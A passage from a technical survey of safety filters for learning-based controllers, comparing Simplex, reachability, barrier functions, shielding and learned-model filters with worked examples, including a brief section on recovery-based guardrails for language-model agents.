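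Jun and Joa try to bound the loss of performance with the same performance-difference identity that underlies conservative policy iteration. Their bound grows with the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the filtered and original policies. It assumes this divergence is finite, but their filter returns a single action while the original policy spreads its probability over a continuous range. This makes the divergence infinite, so the bound sets no limit on the loss.

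### Hazards outside the constraints

The proofs cover only the specified constraints. A filter that only caps room temperatures will let a policy switch a compressor on and off every few minutes, even if this wears out the compressor. Jun and Joa's constraints describe stationary obstacles, so the guarantee does not cover a pedestrian who walks behind the parking car.

The filter checks the predicted state only once per step, so a machine can violate a limit between checks. A vehicle that moves three units per step could pass through a barrier one unit thick without any predicted position falling inside it. Shorter steps or thicker virtual obstacles prevent this, but shorter steps also give the solver less time and require more steps in the plan to cover the same period.

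The filter also requires the current state as an input. Wabersich and colleagues assume direct measurements of the state and do not address how to estimate it. If a temperature sensor reads 2 °C too low and the room is at 28 °C, a filter with a limit of 27 °C plans from 26 °C and calculates that every constraint is satisfied.

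## Other ways to compute a safe fallback

A predictive safety filter searches for a new backup plan at every time step. Other filters do most of the work in advance or replace the search with a simpler check. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, divide all of them into the same three parts:

- The *fallback controller* is a policy whose only job is to keep the machine safe.
- The *monitor* checks whether the fallback could still keep the machine safe after the proposed action.
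- The *intervention rule* determines what happens if the check fails. It can switch to the fallback or choose the closest action that passes.

The safety proof for every design uses the idea behind recursive feasibility, that each approved action leads to a state from which the fallback still works.

A small safe set, such as a single resting state, is usually easy to find. Finding one large enough for the policy to perform its task is hard, and the designs differ mainly in how they do so.

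### Simplex

Simplex, a software architecture from the 1990s, pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one. The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which the simpler controller satisfies all constraints indefinitely. A decision module switches to the simpler controller when the state nears the boundary of this region.

For a linear controller, the region can be an ellipsoid xᵀPx < 1, as in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017). Here x is the deviation from a resting state and P is a matrix computed at design time, so the check takes only a few multiplications. The module acts once per time step, so it also needs a margin. A common choice, described in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to shrink the region by the furthest the state could move in one step.

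An ellipsoid can leave out many safe states. Wabersich and colleagues built a switching filter of this kind for a simulated pendulum with a weak motor. Their parameters imply that about half of the permitted combinations of angle and speed are safe, and that the filter's ellipse covers only about a third of the safe ones.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set by treating control as a game. One player chooses the actions and tries to keep the machine out of the forbidden states, while the other chooses the disturbances and tries to push it in. Let g(x) be a safety margin that is negative exactly in the forbidden states, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The computation starts with V_H(x) = g(x) at the final step H and works backwards:

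V_k(x) = min { g(x), max over u of min over d of V_{k+1}( f(x, u, d) ) }

Here f gives the next state for action u and disturbance d. V_k(x) is the smallest margin reached from step k to step H when both players play optimally. Once further steps no longer change V, the states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest safe set, and the maximising action in each state is the fallback.

The filter passes an action if the next state has V ≥ 0 under every allowed disturbance. It therefore blocks only actions after which a violation could become unavoidable. Hsu and colleagues call this filter "least-restrictive" because no filter with the same guarantee can allow more actions.

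The usual algorithms compute V on a grid, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For the pendulum, which has two, Wabersich's group used a grid of 101 × 201 points, and the computation took about a minute on a laptop. With 100 points per variable, six variables would need a trillion grid points. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous state variables, which is too few for a building with ten room temperatures.

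The grid also introduces numerical errors. Wabersich and colleagues allowed for them by requiring V ≥ 0.02 instead of V ≥ 0, which excludes a thin layer of safe states.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h is positive inside a safe set and zero on its boundary. Instead of waiting for the boundary, the filter limits how fast h may fall. In discrete time, with steps of length Δt, the condition on the next state x′ is

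h(x′) ≥ h(x) − α(h(x)) · Δt

The function α is increasing, with α(0) = 0 and α(h) < h/Δt for positive h. A simple choice is α(h) = c·h, which turns the condition into h(x′) ≥ (1 − cΔt)·h(x). If cΔt = 0.2, h may fall by at most a fifth of its value per step, so it can approach zero but never become negative.

Among the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the proposal. Many implementations use the continuous-time version, dh/dt ≥ −α(h). If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, this version gives a small quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly and reliably. Hsu and colleagues note that the continuous-time version does not account for the change in dh/dt between control cycles, so engineers add a small margin.

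The difficulty is finding an h for which every state in the set has an available action that satisfies the condition. For a vehicle approaching a wall, h has to include the speed as well as the distance d to the wall. Suppose h = d, and the vehicle is 1 m away at 6 m/s and can brake at no more than 5 m/s². After 0.1 seconds of full braking it is 0.425 m away, but the condition with cΔt = 0.2 requires at least 0.8 m.

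No general method exists for finding h for complicated machines. Sum-of-squares programming can search for a polynomial h, but it typically requires polynomial equations of motion, according to Hess and colleagues. A function designed by hand often describes a set much smaller than the largest safe one. The parameters that Wabersich's group uses for the pendulum imply that their barrier function covers less than 40% of the safe states, only slightly more than the switching filter's ellipse.

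### Model predictive shielding

Model predictive shielding, introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), does not compute a large safe set in advance. It needs a fallback controller and a small terminal safe set for that controller, such as the states at rest. At each time step it does the following:

1. Simulate one step of the learned policy.
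2. From the resulting state, simulate the fallback for up to N steps.
3. If the simulated machine satisfies every constraint and reaches the terminal set, apply the policy's action. Otherwise, apply the fallback's action.

The computation per step grows only linearly with N, because this filter simulates one trajectory instead of searching among many. But it depends on a fixed fallback. A predictive safety filter with the same model, horizon and terminal set would pass every action this filter passes, because the simulated fallback is a valid backup plan. It would also pass actions for which only some other plan works.

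The basic version assumes an exact model. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) accounts for disturbances by using a tube around the simulated path, as predictive filters do.

The same idea can relax Simplex's requirement for a verified backup controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation are enough to keep the system safe, so the backup can be a neural network. In the paper's case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft despite occasionally producing unsafe commands.

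### When each filter brakes

Hess and colleagues simulate a vehicle that starts 8 m from a wall at 6 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s². The policy always proposes to coast. The table applies this example to filters that check every 0.1 seconds. The coasting vehicle covers 0.6 m between checks.

| Filter | Allows coasting down to | First intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 4.2 m | Full braking |
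| Barrier function, c = 2 | 6.6 m | Light braking that gradually increases |
| Backup rollout, fallback brakes at 5 m/s² | 4.2 m | Full braking |
| Backup rollout, fallback brakes at 2.5 m/s² | 7.8 m | Braking at 2.5 m/s² |
| Simplex with a one-step margin | 4.85 m | Full braking |

The vehicle needs v²/(2 × 5) = 3.6 m to stop from 6 m/s. The reachability filter allows another 0.1 seconds of coasting if at least 3.6 m will remain afterward, which requires at least 4.2 m at the start of that interval. With continuous checks, as in the version by Hess's group, the filter would not intervene until 3.6 m remained.

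The barrier function is h = d − v²/10, the distance that would remain after a full stop. At 6.6 m it equals 3.0, and one step of coasting reduces it to 2.4, a drop of exactly one fifth, which is the most allowed per step. At 6.2 m the filter has to brake, but only at about 0.6 m/s². The ride is smoother, but the filter overrides the policy while the vehicle still has much more room than it needs.

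The two rollouts show how much the filter's behavior depends on the fallback. If an engineer chooses gentle braking for comfort, the vehicle needs 7.2 m to stop, and the filter intervenes almost at once. Gentle braking also takes 24 steps to stop the vehicle, so with a horizon of 20 steps, every check at 6 m/s would fail, however far away the wall was.

This Simplex rule depends only on the state, not on the proposed action. It therefore has to allow for the worst proposal, full acceleration for one step, even though the policy proposes only to coast.

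If the braking deceleration could be anywhere between 4 and 5 m/s², the reachability game would use the lower value, and the filter would allow coasting only down to 5.1 m.

### Where the methods coincide

In the wall example, h is also the value function V, because d − v²/10 is the closest the vehicle comes to the wall under the best possible braking. Hsu and colleagues state that, in general, a continuously differentiable value function is a valid barrier function for the largest safe set. An engineer can therefore combine the large set from reachability with the smooth intervention of a barrier function. The limit on state variables remains, because the engineer still has to compute V.

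The constant c determines how early the barrier function acts. As c approaches 10 in the example, cΔt approaches 1 and the condition becomes h(x′) ≥ 0. This is the reachability check, and it allows coasting down to 4.2 m. The barrier filter still intervenes differently from the reachability filter, because it brakes only as hard as necessary.

Hsu's group shows that model predictive shielding also becomes the least-restrictive filter if its fallback is the optimal safety policy and its terminal set is the largest safe set. Full braking is the optimal safety policy here, so the first rollout in the table matches reachability even though its terminal set contains only states at rest. Predictive safety filters also approach the least-restrictive filter as their horizon grows.

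### Shields for discrete models

Shields use an MDP with a finite number of states. A program called a model checker computes the risk of each action, which is the probability of reaching a forbidden state if every later action is the safest available. The shield stores these risks in a table and looks them up during operation.

A classical shield blocks every action with a risk above zero. This guarantees safety if the machine starts in a safe state, and it never interferes with a completely safe policy. But when almost every action carries a small risk, the shield may block nearly all of them.

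Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one instead. Their shield allows action a if

δ · risk(a) ≤ lowest risk in that state

for a number δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.1, an action may be up to ten times as risky as the safest. If the lowest risk is 0.1%, the shield allows risks up to 1%, but if the lowest risk is 5%, it allows up to 50%. If a completely safe action exists, the shield blocks everything else that carries any risk at all.

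An absolute threshold avoids these effects. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) normally allows an action if some continuation stays safe for h steps with probability at least 1 − θ. If no action meets this threshold, the shield allows only actions that are nearly as safe as the safest one.

Neither kind of threshold limits the total risk of a run, because the shield checks each action without counting the risk of earlier ones. Suppose the shield allows any action with a 10% risk of an accident. If a policy takes ten such actions and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is 65%. The shield that Galesloot's group combines with SPIBB doesn't limit total risk either, for the same reason.

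Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can both limit the total risk and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose a machine moves from its start to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and the permitted risk is 50%. In each state, one action is safe and the other certainly causes an accident. A policy that takes the bad action in only one of the two states has a risk of exactly 50%, which is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both has a risk of 100%. When the machine is in state 1 and the policy proposes the bad action, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in state 2. It therefore has to block some acceptable policy or allow an unacceptable one.

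Heck's group proposes shields that use the history of a run. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst case for the paths it did not observe, and in the experiments it was no more permissive than a classical shield. Another construction starts from a safe shield and permits additional actions as it processes recorded histories. It is much more permissive and keeps the total risk within the limit, but it may need a very large number of histories.

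The other difficulty is the size of the safety model, which Jansen and colleagues reduce by leaving out rewards. If a warehouse robot has 40 machines to inspect, recording which inspections remain multiplies the number of states by 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. Collisions do not depend on which inspections remain, so the shield can ignore this information. In their experiments, the safety models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones.

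### Comparison and disputes

The table includes predictive safety filters for comparison. Every guarantee assumes that the model and its error bounds are correct.

| Method | Model required | Work in advance | Work per step | Permissiveness | State dimensions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Dynamics under the backup controller | Verify the controller and its region | Check an inequality | Often low | No fixed limit, depends on how engineers find the region | No violations |
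| Reachability | Dynamics and disturbance bounds | Solve a game on a grid | Look up V | Highest possible, apart from grid errors | At most six continuous variables | No violations under bounded disturbances |
| Barrier function | Dynamics, usually linear in the action | Find and verify h | Solve a small quadratic program | Depends on h and α | No fixed limit, but h is hard to find for complex machines | No violations, with disturbances only in robust versions |
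| Model predictive shielding | Simulator | Design a fallback and a terminal set | Simulate up to N + 1 steps | Depends on the fallback | No fixed limit | No violations, with disturbances only in robust versions |
| Predictive safety filter | Dynamics | Design a terminal set and margins | Optimise an N-step plan | Near the highest with a long horizon | Suits large systems | No violations, with disturbances only in robust versions |
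| Shield | MDP with transition probabilities | Run a model checker | Look up risks | Depends on the threshold | Finite number of states | No violations (classical), or a risk limit for each action (absolute threshold) |

Supporters of each design tend to emphasise the others' weak points. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) recommends Simplex for small computers because safety filters chatter (switch rapidly back and forth) and reachability needs too much computation. But chattering comes from hard switching at a boundary, which Simplex also uses, so that complaint seems misdirected. In the pendulum simulation, the simple switching filter chattered badly, while the barrier function did not chatter at all. A Simplex designer can reduce chattering by keeping the backup controller on for longer after each switch, but the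 policy is then in control less of the time.

Wabersich's group, which includes developers of reachability, barrier and predictive methods, is more even-handed. Of the filters compared on the pendulum, the predictive filter with a 20-step horizon changed the policy's actions least in total, and the one with a two-step horizon changed them most. But the group considered these differences small compared with the gap to an ideal filter that is given all future proposals in advance. Predictive filtering also took several orders of magnitude more computation during operation. For a machine this simple, the extra permissiveness may not justify the extra computation, but a two-variable example is weak evidence about machines too complex for reachability.

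A safe set computed in advance may no longer be safe if obstacles move or appear unexpectedly. A rollout, by contrast, can use the latest map. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a robot in an unmapped building that takes an action only if it could still stop afterward within space it has already seen to be free. This keeps the robot safe among stationary obstacles, provided its sensors never mark an occupied space as free.

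More fundamentally, Hess and colleagues object that proving that a set is safe can take as much effort as validating the original controller. If so, the filter saves work only when engineers can reuse the proof, for example after retraining the policy. The proof holds as long as the machine, its constraints and the assumed disturbances stay the same.

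## Filters built on learned models

For most of the filters described so far, an engineer writes down the equations of motion and uses data, if at all, only to estimate the parameters. This is hard for a machine with many variables, and close to impossible when the hazard is a spilled liquid and the only sensor is a camera. A neural network can learn from recordings to predict how such a system behaves, and a second network can learn which states are safe. The earlier proofs still apply in principle, but they require a bound on the network's error, which engineers also have to estimate from data.

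Testing a network on held-out recordings gives its error only at the recorded points. Bounding the error between those points requires an assumption about how quickly it can change. Suppose the measured error never exceeds 0.1, every state lies within 0.05 of a test point, and the error changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. Then the error cannot exceed 0.2 anywhere. But the limit of 2 is an assumption about the real machine, and with many state variables, spacing test points that closely requires too many of them to be practical.

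### How a search finds the model's mistakes

A safety filter can fail even when its learned model has a small average error, because the filter searches for a plan that the model predicts is safe. Suppose a machine is in a state where all 1,000 candidate plans end in a collision, and the model wrongly predicts a safe outcome for 1% of them. A plan chosen at random would have only a 1% chance of being misjudged, but the filter's search will find one of the ten or so misjudged plans and use it as proof of safety.

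Researchers call this model exploitation, and it also affects policies that plan with a world model. It is worse for a filter, because a false backup plan removes the protection against every other mistake.

### UPSi: plans only where the networks agree

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, add a constraint that keeps the search away from such plans. Their filter, UPSi, predicts with an ensemble, here five networks that learn from the same data. Each network predicts the next state and the amount of random noise around it. If the five predictions differ, the data probably say little about that situation. For a machine with one state variable, the certainty of a state and action is

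certainty = noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance)

With several variables, UPSi averages over them. Every step of the plan must have a certainty of at least ξ. At ξ = 0.9, the standard deviation of the disagreement can be at most a third of the noise's standard deviation.

Within this region, UPSi surrounds the predicted path with a tube of ellipsoids. Each ellipsoid grows from the previous one by the predicted noise plus a bound on the error of treating the dynamics as locally linear. A theorem states that the tube contains every state the real machine could reach, under these assumptions:

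- Wherever the certainty is high enough, the average prediction is correct and the networks do not underestimate the noise.
- The noise has a known bound.
- The dynamics and the noise change smoothly, at rates with known limits.

The safety filter depends mostly on the first assumption, because the tube accounts for noise but not for disagreement among the networks. Five networks trained on the same records can agree and still be wrong. If a chiller's filter clogs after training, all five will keep predicting the behaviour of a chiller with a clean filter, and the estimated certainty will stay high.

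Frauenknecht's group checked the theorem on a simulated cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole, and all 100,000 runs stayed inside the predicted tube. The test used one starting state, one sequence of planned actions, a very accurate model, and known smoothness limits, so it confirms the calculation more than the assumptions.

The group also used a simplified version of UPSi, without the formal guarantee, to supervise policies during training. This version leaves out the linearisation error and the tracking controller, and checks certainty only along the centre of the tube. The table compares it with XMPSC, an earlier ensemble filter with no certainty constraint.

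| | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Probability content of the tube | 70% | 95% | 40% |
| Steps without a valid plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Steps without a valid plan, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Actions UPSi changed after training | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| UPSi's solving time per step | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.7 s | 10–26 s |

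UPSi caused fewer constraint violations than XMPSC, especially on the cart-pole and the drone, and the policies learned about as well as without a filter. These results support the certainty constraint. But the drone experiments used a tube with a probability content of 40%, which is far from a worst-case bound, so they provide little evidence about the theorem. Computing an action can also take ten seconds, which is too slow for a real drone.

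The simplified version also has a weak last resort. When the search fails, the filter replays the stored plan. If the search keeps failing until that plan runs out, the filter passes the policy's own action unchanged, because the terminal set has been enlarged using data and the original safe controller may no longer work everywhere in it.

### A learned filter with a certificate

Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, leave out the model during training and check the finished filter instead. They start from the predictive filter for a linear machine, whose next state is Ax + Bu for known matrices A and B. The search for a backup plan is then a quadratic programme, which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints:

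minimise ½ yᵀPy + qᵀy subject to Hy + Wx₀ + b ≥ 0

Here y contains the planned actions, x₀ is the current state, and q depends on the proposed action. Normally H, W and b follow from A, B and the limits on states and actions. Yin's group instead learns them with PPO. The reward penalises constraint violations and large changes to the proposed action, and adds a bonus when the filter leaves that action almost unchanged.

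Unrolling the solver makes this trainable. Each of the ten solver steps is treated as a layer of a neural network, so training can adjust H, W and b through all ten. The programme is small, with four planned actions and 30 constraints. On the cart-pole it takes about 60,000 arithmetic operations per step, compared with 2.2 million for the conventional filter.

The certificate concerns a set of states that satisfy Gx ≤ c. An engineer has to show that for every x₀ in the set and every possible proposal, the filter's action u₀ leads back into the set:

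G(Ax₀ + Bu₀) ≤ c

By induction, the machine then never leaves the safe set. To find the worst case, Yin and colleagues replace the filter's quadratic programme with its optimality conditions, which are equations and inequalities that only its solution satisfies. This gives a single optimisation problem over states, proposals and actions. The problem is nonconvex and hard to solve exactly, but a standard relaxation gives a cautious bound on the worst case. If that bound rules out a violation, the filter is safe.

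A and B appear in the certificate, so the method is model-free only in training, and the certificate is no more trustworthy than the model. The proof also assumes that the solver runs until it converges, whereas Yin's group recommends about ten steps for speed. The worst-case search skips any state in which the learned programme has no solution, because no action satisfies the optimality conditions there. If the safe set is bounded, an engineer can rule out such states by checking only its corners, because the states with a solution form a convex set.

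Yin's group reports no computed certificate for the filters it tested, so the evidence for them comes from simulation. In the cart-pole tests, a standard controller with added noise proposed the actions. The following table shows the percentage of steps in these tests that violated a constraint.

| Task and mean of the noise | No filter | Conventional predictive filter | Ordinary neural network | Learned quadratic programme |
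|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing, 5 | 78.7 | 0 | 7.4 | 0 |
| Balancing, 8 | 85.3 | No solution | 9.6 | 0 |
| Following a path, 5 | 23.3 | 68.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Following a path, 8 | 97.3 | No solution | 0.7 | 0 |

In the third row, the conventional filter made the system less safe than no filter at all. Yin and colleagues attribute this to its short planning horizon. It also planned with a linear approximation of a nonlinear simulator, which could also have reduced safety if the filter left no margin for the approximation error. The comparison favours the learned filter because the conventional one had no stored plan or softened constraints to supply an action when it found no solution. Each setting had 100 episodes, and zero violations in 100 episodes is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3%.

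### Safety computed from camera images

A camera image has too many pixels for any of the calculations above, and nobody can write down which patterns of pixels show that a bag is about to spill. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore compute safety inside a world model. The model compresses each image into a latent state z, a list of 544 numbers in one of their tasks, and predicts how z changes with each action. People or a simulator label some recorded images as failures, and a classifier l(z) learns to assign them negative values.

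A grid over 544 variables is out of the question, so reinforcement learning approximates the reachability value V on imagined runs of the world model. It uses a discounted version of the usual recursion:

V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), max over a of V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted next latent state. As in other reachability filters, the fallback takes over when V is no longer positive.

The discount helps the learning converge but makes V overestimate safety when failure is distant. Suppose l is 1 in safe states and −1 in failures, and the machine is certain to fail k steps from now whatever it does. The formula gives V = 1 − 2γᵏ. At γ = 0.98 this is positive for k ≥ 35, so even a perfectly learned V would classify a state as safe if certain failure were 35 or more steps away. Moving γ closer to 1 increases the k at which this error begins.

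Nakamura and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.984 out of 1 for the learned monitor. This score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe states that trigger an alarm. In simulation, the filter reduced failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy that imitated demonstrations.

In tests on a real Franka arm, the hazard was spilling sweets from an open bag. A single filter supervised a human teleoperator and two learned policies. It corrected the operator's motions that would have led to a spill, did not hinder the better policy and made the worse one safer. It also worked with bag colours and backgrounds that were absent from the training data. These demonstrations show that such a filter can run on a physical robot, but they do not establish a failure rate. Nakamura's group states that even an optimal latent filter would give assurance only relative to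 the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

### Unfamiliar states as failures

The group's next paper, *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), shows how a filter can fail outside the world model's training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy trained a world model on images of a simulated car with two forbidden zones, one of which the car never entered in the training data. When the model simulated a drive into that zone, its predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe position elsewhere. A filter that relies on this prediction will let the car drive in.

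UNISafe measures uncertainty about the transition, using the latent state and the action together. Checking whether the predicted image looks familiar would not catch the error, because the invented safe position looks normal. An ensemble predicts the next latent state, and a formula separates the disagreement between its members from the noise that each member predicts. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, UNISafe counts the transition as a failure, like a collision. The reachability calculation then steers the robot away from unfamiliar states and from any state that would force it into one.

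UNISafe sets the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses the errors on held-out data to decide how large an error still counts as normal. If the held-out recordings come from the same source as the training data, a familiar transition stays below the threshold with a probability the user chooses, such as 95%. This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed dangers, because there are no labelled examples of situations that never occurred in the data.

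Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on three camera-based tasks in simulation and on hardware, including a Franka arm that a person controlled to play Jenga. They report that the filter detected risky situations early and proposed safe, familiar actions instead.

A filter that treats unfamiliar states as dangerous keeps a robot out of new places even if they are harmless. In a cooling plant, a heat wave hotter than any in the data would create an unfamiliar state whatever the controller did. The filter would then have no familiar state to steer towards, and its fallback would not have been trained on such heat.

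### A threshold that moves with the errors

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, object to this caution and let the robot enter unfamiliar states. Their method, Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi), takes a latent filter like Nakamura's and adjusts its switching threshold during operation. After each action, the filter waits for the next image, recomputes the safety value and records by how much its prediction was too high. It then adds a margin to the threshold, large enough to have covered a share 1 − αₜ of the past errors. The share changes at every step:

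αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest prediction was too high by more than the margin, and 0 otherwise. In the car experiments, α was 0.2 and λ was 0.05. Each error therefore lowers αₜ by 0.04, which widens the margin, and each step without an error raises αₜ by 0.01. If αₜ falls to about zero, the margin becomes infinite and the learned safe policy takes over.

The share of errors over T steps exceeds α by at most

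( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ ) / ( Tλ )

If α₁ = 0.2 and T = 1,000, this is 0.017, so there can be at most 217 errors in 1,000 steps. Unusually, the result needs no assumption about the machine or the quality of the learned values. It holds for any sequence of errors because the rule responds to each one.

An average error rate shows very little about the safety of a single run. If one error at step 300 leads to a collision that ends the run, the error rate is 0.3%, far below the permitted 20%. Errors can also cluster, because αₜ may rise to 1 over a long stretch with few errors, and about 25 errors in a row can then occur before the filter has to hand over control.

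The bound also does not apply separately to the steps on which the task policy is active. In one experiment, the safe policy was active for 424 of 1,000 steps. If 200 errors all occurred on the other 576 steps, the error rate on those steps would be 35%.

ACoFi defines an error as the difference between two outputs of the same learned function, one step apart. If the function is wrong about a hazard both before and after the action, ACoFi records no error. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft and note that it does not certify the safe policy either.

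ACoFi was compared with a fixed threshold in two simulations. In the first, a car that could only steer drove to a goal five times per run, with or without random disturbances that were absent from training. In the second, a car navigated among randomly placed obstacles. A step counted as unsafe when the learned safety value was too low, even if the car did not collide with anything.

| Average unsafe steps per run | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi, α = 0.2 |
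|---|---|---|---|
| First task, as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| First task, disturbed speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| First task, disturbed steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| First task, both disturbances | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Second task | 287 | 140 | 36 |

ACoFi did better than the fixed threshold in every row. In the first task, all the cars reached their goals. In the second, the unfiltered policy reached 5.9 goals per run, while with either filter it reached about 1.2, so comparing the filters only with each other doesn't show how much they reduce the number of goals reached.

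*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) describes calibration before deployment. The method runs the filtered system many times and picks one random state from each run, because states from the same run depend on each other. It then simulates the safe policy from each of these states and compares the safety achieved with the learned value. Unlike ACoFi, this method checks the learned values against outcomes, but it needs a simulator and will not detect later changes in the machine.

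### When the closest safe action is to stop

Most filters choose the safe action closest to the one the policy proposes. *Risk-Triggered Search* (Deng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can leave a robot stuck, as happened with Jun and Joa's parked car. Suppose the policy proposes moving straight towards a wall at speed v, and the only safe actions are to stop or to move sideways at some speed w. The squared distance to the proposal is v² for stopping and v² + w² for moving sideways, so the filter always stops the robot. The policy makes the same proposal at the next step, and the filter stops the robot again.

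Their remedy is to penalise the change in speed as well:

v² + w² + (w − v)² = 2(w − v/2)² + 1.5v²

The penalty for stopping is now 2v², and the penalty for moving sideways at half speed is 1.5v². The robot therefore slides along the wall and may find a way round it. Leaving a proposal unchanged still carries no penalty, so altering a safe proposal would not reduce the penalty.

The method uses a world model without retraining it. A small added network, the risk head, uses the predicted latent states to estimate whether a plan would break a constraint at any point. If the policy's plan passes, the robot executes it. Otherwise, the filter searches 385 candidates for the closest plan that passes. In a maze task, changing only how the search measures distance cut needless stops from 2.1 to 0.7 per episode. The share of runs that reached the goal without a violation rose from 72% to 76%, but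 the share with a violation also rose, from 7.6% to 9.1%, because a robot that keeps moving has more chances to hit something.

The complete method raised the share of safe arrivals in all three navigation and arm-control tasks:

| | Safe arrivals, no filter | Safe arrivals, filtered | Runs with a violation, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 75.5% | 88.2% | 2.3% |
| Jointed arm | 8.5% | 50.2% | 37.8% |
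| Maze | 50.0% | 77.3% | 8.6% |

On the jointed arm, a comparison method with a separate recovery mode arrived safely about as often but had violations in only 22% of runs. Model exploitation may explain part of this gap in violations, though Deng and colleagues did not test that explanation. The risk head flagged about 95% of dangerous plans on the arm. If all 385 candidates were dangerous and its mistakes were independent, about 20 would still pass, and the search would choose among them. The risk head probably makes the same mistakes on similar plans, so the true number could be much higher or lower.

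### Filtering the output of a language model

*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies the same design to agents built on language models. The usual guardrail blocks any output that looks harmful. Blocking is a poor fallback for an agent in the middle of a task because, for example, a car driven by a language model does not stop when the model's next command is blocked.

The paper's *predictive guardrails* treat the agent's behaviour as a sequence of decisions and work in a learned latent space, as Nakamura's filters do. Reinforcement learning trains them on the outcomes of actions, so they can assess an output by its consequences and replace an unsafe one with one that returns the agent to safety. They can supervise different language models without retraining those models. In simulated driving, online shopping and assistant tasks, the guardrails prevented more harm than flag-and-block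 methods and let the agent complete the tasks better.

This result supports replacing refusal with recovery, but the method has no safety proof. Training needs a simulator that can reliably distinguish safe outcomes from unsafe ones, and the paper calls this an open challenge for many kinds of agent. Crashes are easy to define in a driving simulator, but the harm from advice may depend on what a person does with it weeks later. The guardrails also enforce one fixed definition of safety, so a user with different needs would have to train new ones.

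### From proofs to failure rates

The following order starts with the guarantee that comes closest to "the constraints hold at every step", under a condition that engineers can check.

| Filter | What it establishes | Condition | Can engineers check the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, with certificate | The machine never leaves the safe set | A linear machine with known A and B, and a solver that converges | Yes, apart from errors in A and B |
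| Frauenknecht and colleagues, full version | The tube contains every reachable state | Correct predictions wherever the networks agree | Only by sampling |
| Huriot and colleagues | A limit on the average rate of overoptimistic predictions | The filter follows the update rule | Yes, but the limit does not concern real violations |
| Seo and colleagues | A limit on false alarms in familiar situations | New data resemble the held-out data | Partly, and not for new hazards |
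| Nakamura and colleagues, Deng and colleagues, *From Refusal to Recovery* | Measured results only | Use resembles the tests | Only by further testing |

The first two rows describe the filters as the theorems define them. The versions used in the control experiments belong in the last row because one had no computed certificate and the other omitted the conditions its proof requires.

Measured results also need enough runs. ACoFi had a perfect score in the undisturbed car task, but with only 16 runs, the true share of runs with unsafe steps could be as high as 17% at 95% confidence. A measured failure rate also applies only to the policy that was tested. A different policy may push the machine into states where the learned model is less accurate, so engineers have to repeat the measurements whenever they retrain the policy, unless they have a proof that holds for every policy.

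## Simulation studies of improvement over a baseline

SPIBB's theorem gives no useful guarantee at the count thresholds people use in practice, so the case for the method depends on simulation. The SPI guarantee is about repeated draws of the data, which a simulator can generate.

### Collecting the data 100,000 times

In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Romain Laroche and his co-authors used a design that later work on SPIBB has largely followed. Each repetition has three steps:

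1. Run the baseline in a simulated MDP to generate a dataset.
2. Train one policy on this dataset with each algorithm.
3. Compute how well each policy performs in the true MDP, which the experimenter knows and the algorithms do not.

Laroche's group repeated this 100,000 times. The mean over all runs shows whether an algorithm usually helps. The 1%-CVaR, here the mean over the worst 1,000 runs, shows how badly it performs when the data are misleading.

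A 1%-CVaR above the baseline implies that fewer than 1% of the 100,000 policies were worse than the baseline, because if all of the worst 1,000 were worse, their mean would be too. It is a stronger result than a failure rate below 1%, since ten disastrous policies can pull the 1%-CVaR below the baseline even if the other 99,990 are no worse than the baseline.

### Ordinary learning on a small grid

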